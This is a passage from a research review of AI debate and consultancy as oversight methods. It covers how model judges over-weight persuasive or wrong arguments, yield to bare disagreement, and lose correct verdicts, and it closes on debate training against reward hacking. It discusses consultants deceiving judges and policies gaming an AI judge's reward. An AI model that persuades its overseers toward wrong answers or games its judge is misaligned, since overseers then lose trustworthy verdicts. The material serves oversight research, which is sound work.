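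People rarely have to estimate that in ordinary life. They mostly argue for what they believe, so a good argument from an informed person is some evidence that the claim is true. But when a capable model has to defend B, the judge should expect a good argument whether or not B is correct.

Model judges seem to give explanations too much weight. Cai and colleagues attached explanations to right and wrong answers alike, so having an explanation was no evidence that an answer was right. They used signal detection theory to separate discriminability, which is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, from the decision criterion, which is how much support the judge needs before accepting an answer. Plausible explanations lowered the criterion by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, with no clear change in discriminability. When a judge had called a wrong answer definitely incorrect,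 adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36 to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for empty filler text.

A judge who leans towards any answer that comes with a good explanation will be pulled both ways in a debate, and the two pulls may partly cancel. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so nothing offsets the pull. The results of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* imply that when the consultant opposed a judge's first answer, people switched in 62 of 83 sessions if the consultant was right and in 71 of 140 if the consultant was wrong. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the consultant was right as when the consultant was wrong, while their first answers in these sessions were about 1.7 times as likely to be right as wrong. They would have done slightly better by never switching, with 140 correct answers instead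 of 131.

The relative strength of two cases carries information, so refusing to listen is not a general solution. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) describe the same tension for courts, where a judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. They give models legal questions that divided appeal judges and vary which advocate argues each side. The facts and the law stay the same, so a verdict that changes with the advocates depends on something other than the merits. They chose hard questions partly because they expect a competent judge to answer easy ones the same way whatever the advocates argue.

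### When the AI chooses its side

In open consultancy, the AI's choice of answer is evidence even before the judge reads the argument. Suppose again that the AI is right 84% of the time and that its errors are independent of the judge's. It picks B on 84% of the questions where B is right and 16% of those where A is right, so its choice of B multiplies the odds in favor of B by 5.25. A judge who is 80% sure of A starts with odds of only 4 to 1 for A and should switch to B. A judge who is 90% sure should keep A, but with confidence reduced to about 63%. With two possible answers, a judge who disagrees with the AI should switch if the AI's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence.

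A judge who follows this rule will still give up some right answers. On 100 questions where the judge is 80% sure and gets 80 right, switching at every disagreement loses about 13 right answers and corrects about 17 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 84% despite a loss rate of 16%. Good updating involves these losses, and an operator who told the judge never to switch would prevent them but also lose the larger gains.

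The assumption of independent errors may fail, because questions the judge is only 80% sure about may be hard for the AI too. If the AI gets just 75% of such questions right, the judge should keep its answer. Chen and colleagues found that different models often err on different questions. In their error-detection tasks, always siding with whichever of two models was right would have produced 18 to 77% fewer errors than the better model made. But a judge can't infer from this how accurate the AI is on the questions the judge is unsure about.

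Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models follow the rule in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the scores it gave each option. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. This adviser was fictitious and offered no arguments. The table shows what happened when the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, with the weights worked out from the published thresholds:

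| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an ideal judge switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched | Proper weight of the advice | Weight implied by Gemma's switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 1 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 1.5 to 1 | about 12 to 1 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 2.3 to 1 | about 24 to 1 |

Advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, yet it reversed most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. At 70% accuracy, Gemma over-weighted the advice about as badly as the imaginary judge who read 2 to 1 as 20 to 1. Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice raised it by nearly the right amount. When the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, it switched after opposing advice 39% of the time, down from 85%.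 Much of that drop came from a separate bias, in which merely seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident in it.

GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also over-weighted opposition. All of these models are now old, and they were shown bare statements of disagreement rather than debates, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models or for debates. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people who had read the same arguments, and found that some models were too resistant, some too receptive and some neither. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models follow Bayesian updating fairly well by default but make predictable errors, such as sharply lowering the probability of a conviction when weak evidence follows strong evidence. Over-weighting opposition therefore seems to be a fault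 of particular judges, which would help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 gave up many more right answers than GPT-5.2 after debates on the same statements.

### What competition guarantees

Competition between debaters is supposed to give the judge something worth weighing. Chen and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 2.4, that competition alone can't guarantee this. Their model makes these assumptions:

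- The question has two possible answers, and each debater cares only about getting the judge to pick its own.
- Before the debate, the judge has both debaters' initial reasoning.
- Messages cost nothing to send, and each can shift the judge's odds only by a limited amount.
- The judge weighs all the evidence perfectly, by Bayes' rule.

They then work out the judge's error rate in the worst Nash equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone. Writing *V* for that error rate and *R*₀ for the lowest error rate the judge could achieve from the initial reasoning alone, they show that

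*V* = *R*₀

*V* can't be higher than *R*₀ because, as in Good's reasoning, the judge can ignore the debate. It can't be lower because of what economists call a babbling equilibrium. Debaters gain only from the verdict and face no greater penalty for a false message than for a true one, so a way of arguing that works when A is right works equally well when B is right. If both debaters argue the same way whatever the truth is, the transcript contains no information about the answer.

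This result is a worst case. Chen and colleagues point out that informative equilibria also exist, and the gains that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues measured suggest that some debates reach them. For that to happen, something must make the true answer easier to defend. Verified quotations helped do this in the hidden-text experiments, because a debater cannot quote a passage that the story does not contain. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues assume, that would have the same effect. The model leaves out such advantages by assuming that every message is equally easy to send, whether true or false, so its result is best read as a warning about debates in which the judge can check very little.

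The proposition alone does not explain the losses, because a perfect judge never does worse than *R*₀. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to imperfect judges, and they found many invented facts and overconfident claims in the competitive transcripts. Competitive debate also did worse as they added rounds, although a perfect judge would have ignored uninformative messages, however many there were.

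### Which known questions are most at risk

If over-weighting causes the losses, they should be most common among right answers that the judge holds with little confidence. A judge who treats a typical opposing case as 20-to-1 evidence against their answer will abandon any answer held with less than about 95% confidence and keep the rest. Gemma's switching rate did fall steeply above a confidence threshold. The evidence from people is weaker. In the COVID-19 experiment, less confident judges lost more right answers in consultancy, but confidence made almost no difference to losses in debate. Judges also have the most to gain from help when their confidence is low. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who began with low confidence gained about four points more from debate than those who began with high confidence, though the difference was not significant.

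A judge that can answer a question correctly may still accept a well-defended wrong answer, although the risk should be lower on easy questions. Cai and colleagues included 70 easy questions that their judges answered with 93% accuracy. Persuasive explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers to these questions from 84% to 77%, compared with a fall from 42% to 30% on the main set. The rate on easy questions fell by about six percentage points even for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered all of them correctly.

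A judge should be more likely to give up a correct answer that it remembers but cannot justify than one it can work out again. For example, someone who vaguely recalls a ban on supersonic flights cannot check a detailed story about exploratory research, so they cannot tell how easily a debater could have made it up. The risk should also be higher when there is an unusually good case for the wrong answer, for instance because that answer is a common misconception or is true under another reading of the question.

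In open consultancy, even a judge who weighs everything well will give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong and its record seems to justify more confidence in its answer than the judge has in their own. The judge could avoid these losses only by knowing which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong.

An operator can check the main prediction by recording the judge's confidence before it sees the AI's help, then comparing how often it gives up correct answers at each confidence level. If it gives them up just as often when it was confident as when it was unsure, over-weighting is probably not the main cause. The operator should then look for something that affects all answers equally, such as a transcript too long for the judge to follow.

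## Testing whether persuasion, distraction or length caused the errors

A judge who does worse after reading a transcript may have given the wrong side's case too much weight, backed down simply because someone disagreed, or lost track of the question in a long text. An operator can separate these causes by changing one feature of the protocol at a time and counting the losses again.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
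|---|---|---|
| The wrong side's arguments persuade the judge | Losses mostly disappear when the judge sees the answers without the arguments | Answer-only condition |
| The judge yields to any disagreement | A challenge with no reasons causes about as many losses as a full argument | A bare "Are you sure?" |
| Irrelevant text distracts the judge | Text that has nothing to do with either answer also causes losses | Neutral text as long as the transcript |
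| Length itself degrades judgment | Losses grow with the number of words, whatever they say | Fewer turns |
| The format suggests that one side must be right | The judge endorses one of two wrong answers | The two answers side by side with no exchange, including questions where both are wrong |

Separating the effects of persuasion, distraction and length takes more than one control. If the judge's accuracy recovers in the answer-only condition, the transcript caused the errors, but any of the three could be responsible because this condition removes them all. Neutral text of the same length removes only the arguments. If accuracy still falls with that text, the operator can try a short neutral passage, which should also lower accuracy if the problem is distraction but not if it is length.

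The last explanation, that judges assume one side must be right, matters only where both answers can be wrong. In most debate experiments exactly one of the two answers is right, so that assumption is correct and cannot explain losses such as Claude Sonnet 4's. The operator should also test both answer orders before running any of these controls, because most of Gemma-3-4B's problems came from the order of the arguments, which none of the five explanations covers.

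### Removing the transcript

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a direct test of what transcripts add, using coding tasks and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. The debaters wrote their own solutions instead of defending assigned answers, and the judge could accept both solutions or reject both. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. There were seven formats:

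- two solutions and a debate between the systems that wrote them
- one solution and an exchange between its proposer and a critic
- two solutions, with a separate defence of each and no interaction (consultancy)
- one solution and its proposer's defence (consultancy)
- two solutions with no speeches
- one solution with no speeches
- the question alone, which the judge had to solve

Removing the speeches left accuracy the same or raised it in nearly every condition. On coding, judges did significantly better with no speeches than with either kind of debate (p < 0.001). On the puzzles, they did as well with no speeches as with the better of debate and consultancy. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one.

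The largest effect was in coding rounds where GPT-5-nano saw two solutions. The model endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time with no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Both solutions passed the tests in 82% of the coding rounds, so these rates describe a minority of rounds.

Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. About 16% of all verdicts therefore became wrong and at most 5% became right, so accuracy fell by at least 11 percentage points. Consultancy with two solutions changed only 4.6% of verdicts, even though it also gave the judge two rounds of speeches about each solution. Unless the debate speeches were much longer than the consultancy speeches, the amount of text probably explains little of the drop in accuracy.

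Another comparison suggests the speeches' content mattered. Elasky and Nakasako generated four candidate speeches at each turn and kept the one with the highest score, leaving the solutions unchanged. On the puzzles with one GPT-5-mini solution, this raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The format and the number of speeches stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the speeches' content or wording. The benefit did not extend to coding, where selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate in the one-solution format.

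Elasky and Nakasako attribute the 90% figure to the debate format. They think a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. But a judge who always picked one winner would endorse only half of the wrong solutions in these rounds. If the 90% counts each wrong solution separately, the judge must often have endorsed both. Preliminary data in the same study suggest a bias towards calling both solutions correct, so the exchange may have made both look better rather than making one look like the winner.

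The answer key also had errors. The coding tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks in which a solution counts as right if it passes the tests. Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired some of the tasks after finding 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that a fuller review of the original tasks had flagged problems in 646. In one, the instructions defined a range of dates as including both its first and last day, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge endorsed both, so a reasonable verdict counted as a mistake.

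Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% figure to such faults rather than to debate itself. This may be partly right, but they did not report rerunning the February comparison on the repaired tasks. Faulty tests also do not fully explain the results. Without speeches, the same judge rejected 70% of the solutions that failed the tests, which would be surprising if most of those solutions were sound. Speeches also did not help the judge on the puzzles, which have exact answers.

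The later experiments by Elasky and colleagues used newer models, one solution per problem and a set of programming problems with better tests. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, for two of the pairs:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's first speech | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
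| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.787 |

The Qwen judge did far better with a critic than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did not improve, but its largest drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The harm seen in February did not recur, but the models, tasks and format had all changed, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

### Disagreement without an argument

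If judges yield to any disagreement, we would expect them to give up right answers even when nobody offers a reason. Two small models did this when Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked them trivia questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer on 79 of the 159 questions it had got right, and Llama-3.2-1B did so on 62 of 164. Llama withdrew another 24 right answers without giving a new one. Across four kinds of pushback, each model corrected only about 13% of its wrong answers.

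Repeating the question also made the models in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' study give up some right answers, so disagreement doesn't explain all of these losses. An operator who uses a bare challenge as a control should therefore compare it with simply repeating the question.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, extended the test to eight models, with five wordings of each kind of pushback. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula to their rates:

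| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |

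Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that, at every model size, pushback would turn right answers wrong more often than it turned wrong answers right. They found instead that the two rates were about equal in models with 7 billion or more parameters, and they describe asking such a model to double-check as roughly neutral. That is true only if the model is right about half the time to begin with. At these rates, Qwen2.5-14B would lose about nine percentage points if it started at 85% accuracy. The rates at which wrong answers were corrected are also imprecise, since each is based on between 120 and 224 replies.

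The effect of the wording also suggests that the models were not weighing evidence. Neither the plain doubt nor the emotional appeal contained any information about the answer, but the two models reacted to them in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer after plain doubt but not after an emotional appeal on 49 questions, and did the reverse on 15. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 19 and 45.

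Aamir and Bin Adil also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that distinguished giving in from holding firm. When they removed this pattern from Qwen2.5-7B, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The same procedure had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the yielding in Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to depend on this pattern, but most of it remained without the pattern.

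In all these tests a user contradicts the model's answer, whereas a debate judge reads two outside systems contradicting each other. The test by Kumaran and colleagues is closer to consultancy. In it, Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight to a fictitious adviser's disagreement, although the adviser gave no argument.

### The same counter-argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the argument the same and varied how they presented it to the model. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. For each model, the researchers collected questions that another model had answered differently. They then showed the model the other answer and its reasoning, either as a user's reply to its own first answer or side by side with that answer in a new session, where it had to pick the more accurate one.

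In roughly half of the cases the model's first answer was right and the rival answer wrong. Where the first answer was wrong, the rival answer was always right. Kim and Khashabi also shortened the reply and tried more casual wordings. The table averages the eight models:

| What the model saw | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with the rival answer only, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
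| Reply with about half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 60% |
| Reply with all of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| Both answers side by side, with all of the reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is" and the rival answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be" and the rival answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

Models gave up right answers 14 percentage points more often when the same reasoning came as a user's reply than when it appeared side by side with their own. Being challenged therefore adds to the effect of the argument. But models still gave up 31% of right answers in the side-by-side format, which is closer to what a debate judge sees. One model, GPT-4o-mini, instead gave up more right answers side by side (36%) than after a reply (27%).

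These rates are high partly because the test uses only questions on which two models disagreed, so they do not predict losses over a whole dataset.

More reasoning made the reply more persuasive, with losses rising from 16% to 45%. It also made the reply longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of content from that of length. To check, Kim and Khashabi had another model score the quality of both sides' reasoning on 319 of the disagreements. When the first model had switched answers, the rival reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average on a 25-point scale. When it had kept its answer, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. This suggests that content matters, though the scoring model may give longer text higher scores.

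Extra reasoning did not make the switches more reliable. Models that saw only the rival answer were about 1.9 times as likely to switch when they were wrong as when they were right. The ratio fell to about 1.5 when they saw the full reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations had a similar effect on their judges.

The most damaging message, "The answer should be C", was one of the shortest and gave no reasons, yet it reversed 76% of right answers. Unlike the formal reply, it did not include a request to consider the earlier analysis, so models may have treated it as an instruction from the user. A debate judge gets no such instruction, so the 76% probably overstates how often a judge would give up a right answer. Still, the result shows that a short message with no argument can make a model do so.

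### Fewer turns and more text

If length degrades judgment, shortening the debate should help. Kenton and colleagues cut debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on judges' accuracy. They note that Khan and colleagues found the same for debates about hidden stories. The later turns therefore probably didn't do much harm on average. The result is weaker evidence about the opening arguments, because a one-turn debate still includes them, and a small effect on one judge might not show up in the average.

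Elasky and colleagues found similar results. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's verdict after the critic's first speech matched its verdict after the full debate on 94 to 99% of problems. In the pairs where debate did not help, removing the later speeches did not make it helpful.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a different kind of debate, in which several copies of one model take on roles such as critic and scientist and discuss two answers before judging them. They measured how often the verdict was inconsistent when the answers swapped places, not how often it was wrong. For Qwen3-4B, discussion raised inconsistency from 13% to 33% on the easier comparisons. Cutting the discussion from two rounds to one still left verdicts less consistent than with no discussion. On the harder comparisons, however, discussion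 lowered a larger Qwen model's inconsistency from 65% to 52%.

Other results fit the length explanation better. Competitive debate did worse as Chen and colleagues added rounds, though each round also added new claims. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, who wrote and defended another solution without seeing the first. The small judge Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003), while the larger Qwen3.5-35B's did not change significantly. This suggests that a weak judge may struggle with more material even when nobody attacks a solution. But the extra text argued for another solution, so persuasion could also explain the drop.

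A judge can also reason its way from the right answer to a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues examined rounds in which the proposer and the critic agreed that a solution was correct. The judge accepted the solution after the critic's first speech but rejected it after the full debate. It had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake. Persuasion by the wrong side cannot explain these errors, because neither system had argued for rejecting the solution. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge's instructions to look for faults contributed. An operator should therefore read some of the judge's reasoning before attributing such errors to the debaters.

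### What remains untested

Persuasion by content has the best support, because selecting different speeches changed the judge's accuracy while the format stayed the same. Presentation can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing one side's rhetorical style shifted the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

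Models, especially small ones, clearly yield to disagreement when a user challenges them. How much this contributes to losses in debate is uncertain, since most models gave up fewer right answers when they compared the two sides in a new session. Yielding could also matter more for judges that summarise a critic's claims than for those that check them.

Length is unlikely to be the main cause in debates of up to three turns, but it remains possible for very weak judges and in longer debates. There is little firm evidence for the idea that one side must be right, because the result that suggested it came from coding tasks with unreliable tests.

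Distraction is the hardest to assess because none of the debate or consultancy experiments cited here gave the judge neutral text as long as the transcript. Cai and colleagues ran the closest test, in which empty filler changed far fewer correct verdicts than plausible explanations did. This suggests that content matters more than the mere presence of text, but a single explanation about an image gives the judge much less to process than a debate does.

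An operator could run the missing control by giving the judge a transcript of the same length from a debate about an unrelated question. This keeps the tone and layout but removes the relevant arguments. The judge may ignore off-topic text, so another version should use a passage on the right subject that does not favour either answer. If the judge switches from right answers to wrong ones as often as it does after the real debate, the operator should shorten the transcript before trying to make the judge more sceptical. If it rarely switches, the operator should next compare the real debate with a bare statement that another system chose the other answer.

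The test could need about 175 questions in each condition, all of which the judge had answered correctly alone. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 13.6% of its right answers in consultancy. If neutral text caused it to lose 5%, that many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually reduce the number needed.

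## How stronger debaters and stronger judges change the losses

A more persuasive consultant usually makes the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters can make the judge more accurate if the one defending the right answer improves more than its opponent. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes alone, so consultancy and debate have fewer to correct.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

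In 2024 Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the AI was. They had models write several versions of each argument. Another model then picked the most convincing one without seeing the story, which was also hidden from the judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. This produced 20 debaters of different skill from four models. The researchers rated them on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict who will win.

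Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate. In consultancy, choosing more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because it helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers, which leaves more room to improve at defending wrong ones, for instance by deception.

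The more accurate a judge is alone, the larger the truthful side's Elo advantage must be for debate to help. A side rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time, which was the model judges' accuracy after debate. For debate to help a judge who is 90% accurate alone, the truthful side needs an advantage of more than 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 380 points.

Better judges also helped. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at every level of debater skill. But these judges were nearly guessing when they answered alone, so the trend is weak evidence about judges losing answers they knew. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, stronger debaters still raised judges' accuracy, but by less.

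### Five pairs of models with a critic

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested newer models, using a critic that was free to agree with the proposer. Debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy by about 14, 14 and 16 points for three pairs of models, and had almost no effect for the other two. The table adds the share of wrong verdicts, including the critic's own:

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
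|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% | −0.2 |

The baselines are consultancy and the answer-only condition, and neither has the judge solve the problem alone. The experiment therefore measures what a critic adds to a stronger model's solution, but not whether the judge would have done better without seeing that solution.

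Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since all five critics were and two of them still did not help.

The table fits the first condition. In the three successful pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did when it saw only the solution, and the judge's macro-F1 with the critic was within three points of the critic's own. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse.

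To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning for signs that a judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code on an example or deriving the rule of a puzzle. In the successful pairs, the judge had done so in 78 to 100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own work 67 to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, adding a critic lowered the rate from 61–67% to 25–53%.

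No person has yet checked Claude's labels, although labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain drops as large as the gpt-oss judge's. A bigger limitation is that both unsuccessful pairs had a mediocre critic and a judge that does not check. With only five pairs, we can't tell whether a better critic alone would have helped, or whether checking alone would have.

### One debate that worked and one that failed

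In one coding problem, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Qwen3.5-122B's solution set the minimum total at *n*, but the correct minimum is 2*n* − 1. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which had only the solution to read, ran the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no fault and accepted it.

The critic pointed out the true minimum total. The judge rederived it, then came up with a test that neither debater had run. A tree with three nodes has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program's check would accept 3. The judge rejected the solution, which failed six of its ten hidden tests.

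In the failed debate, a program printed 4 for input 0 when it should have printed 1. The gpt-oss critic identified this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. Running three lines of code would have revealed the error. Instead, the judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for 0 that wasn't in the code, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. The judge was misled more by its own invented check than by the wrong side's arguments.

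### Losses behind the gains

These experiments also show that a protocol can help on average while reversing many right verdicts. For four of the pairs, Elasky and colleagues published enough data to compare the judge's verdict on the same solution before and after the proposer defended it. Consultancy reduced the Opus judge's errors overall, correcting 25 of its 44 wrong verdicts but reversing 17 of its 75 right ones. Qwen3-4B corrected about 108 of 248 wrong verdicts and reversed about 88 of 741 right ones (12%). Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second reading anyway.

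Debate also caused losses. Qwen3-4B accepted about 35 more wrong solutions after debate than when it saw only the solution, so debate must have turned at least that many correct rejections into errors. It also accepted about 62 more correct solutions, so these losses don't show in its overall error rate. The speeches after the critic's opening changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, about 65 for the worse and 67 for the better.

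The choice of baseline matters even more in the mathematics results that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added in June 2026. The table shows macro-F1:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

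All three judges did worse with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution, than when they saw only the solution. For the gpt-oss judge, debate only made up for this loss, though the researchers count its gain of about six points over consultancy as a success. For Qwen3-4B, debate did not fully make up for the loss. Only the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better with debate than with the solution alone.

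A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it penalises judges who accept nearly everything, as they often do in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with the differences in plain accuracy. Debate beat consultancy by 8 to 11 points for the three successful pairs on code and puzzles, so the main result does not depend on the measure. But the gain on mathematics for Qwen3.5-35B shrank from 15.5 points in macro-F1 to 2.5 in accuracy.

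### What happens as the judge catches up

Suppose a judge copies a critic that is right 90% of the time, and the two make errors independently. The judge then loses 10% of its right verdicts and corrects 90% of its wrong ones. It breaks even if its accuracy alone was 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, the same as the critic's. A judge that was 80% accurate alone gains ten points, and one that was 95% accurate loses five. These net changes are the same even if the errors overlap, because a judge that copies the critic is always as accurate as the critic.

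Real judges seem to fall somewhere between copying and checking. In the coding experiments, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Copying does not explain the whole gap, because critics are more likely to be wrong on problems that the judge would also find hard. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution. This seems to conflict with the high verification rates they report for the Qwen judge. One possible explanation is that those rates come from Claude's review of correct verdicts, and the judge may check less, or less well, when it accepts a critic's mistake.

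A direct test of a stronger judge is consistent with this. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen transcripts the same but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. When the judge saw only the solution, macro-F1 rose from 0.661 to 0.801. After debate, it rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with a simpler judge prompt the advantage was no longer significant.

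The better judge did not lose accuracy on average, but it gained almost nothing from a protocol that had greatly helped the weaker judge. If operators keep improving the judge while using the same critic, the critic will eventually be able to talk the judge out of more right verdicts than wrong ones, unless the judge also gets better at rejecting false objections.

### A stronger agent against a fixed judge

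Language models differ in many ways besides persuasiveness, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stronger debater. A 2026 experiment with images avoided this problem by using software to calculate the best moves. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent made a claim about what the image showed, such as a handwritten 7, and chose all four cells to support it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The agents' skill ranged from picking cells at random to picking the ones that would best sway the judge.

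The judge had trained only on randomly chosen cells and did not learn during the experiment. As the consultant became more skilled, the judge named the right class less often. Across six sets of images, its accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower with perfect play than with random picking. With debate, the difference ranged from 4.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

This supports the idea that an opponent stops a skilled agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but it does not show that debate makes a judge better than it would be alone. With random picking, the agent's answer is the judge's average opinion over all possible sets of four cells. Debate never beat random picking by more than 2.9 points at any level of skill, so it mostly prevented a loss.

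These figures measure how often the agent's own answer was right. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy changed differently. On five of the six image sets, it first rose as the consultant found more informative cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. An operator who tested only moderately skilled consultants would have concluded that more skill improves the judge's accuracy.

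Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that each protocol produced. On handwritten digits, a trained judge that could see the agent's claim was 94.4% accurate with consultancy and 93.3 to 94.1% with two-turn debate. Debate therefore seems most useful for judges who have not learned how an AI will try to sway them. Most human judges and off-the-shelf models have not learned this, though they read arguments rather than cells of an image.

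### Training debaters to win

Most experiments so far used debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking is when the model learns to get better verdicts without giving better answers.

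In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic won the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

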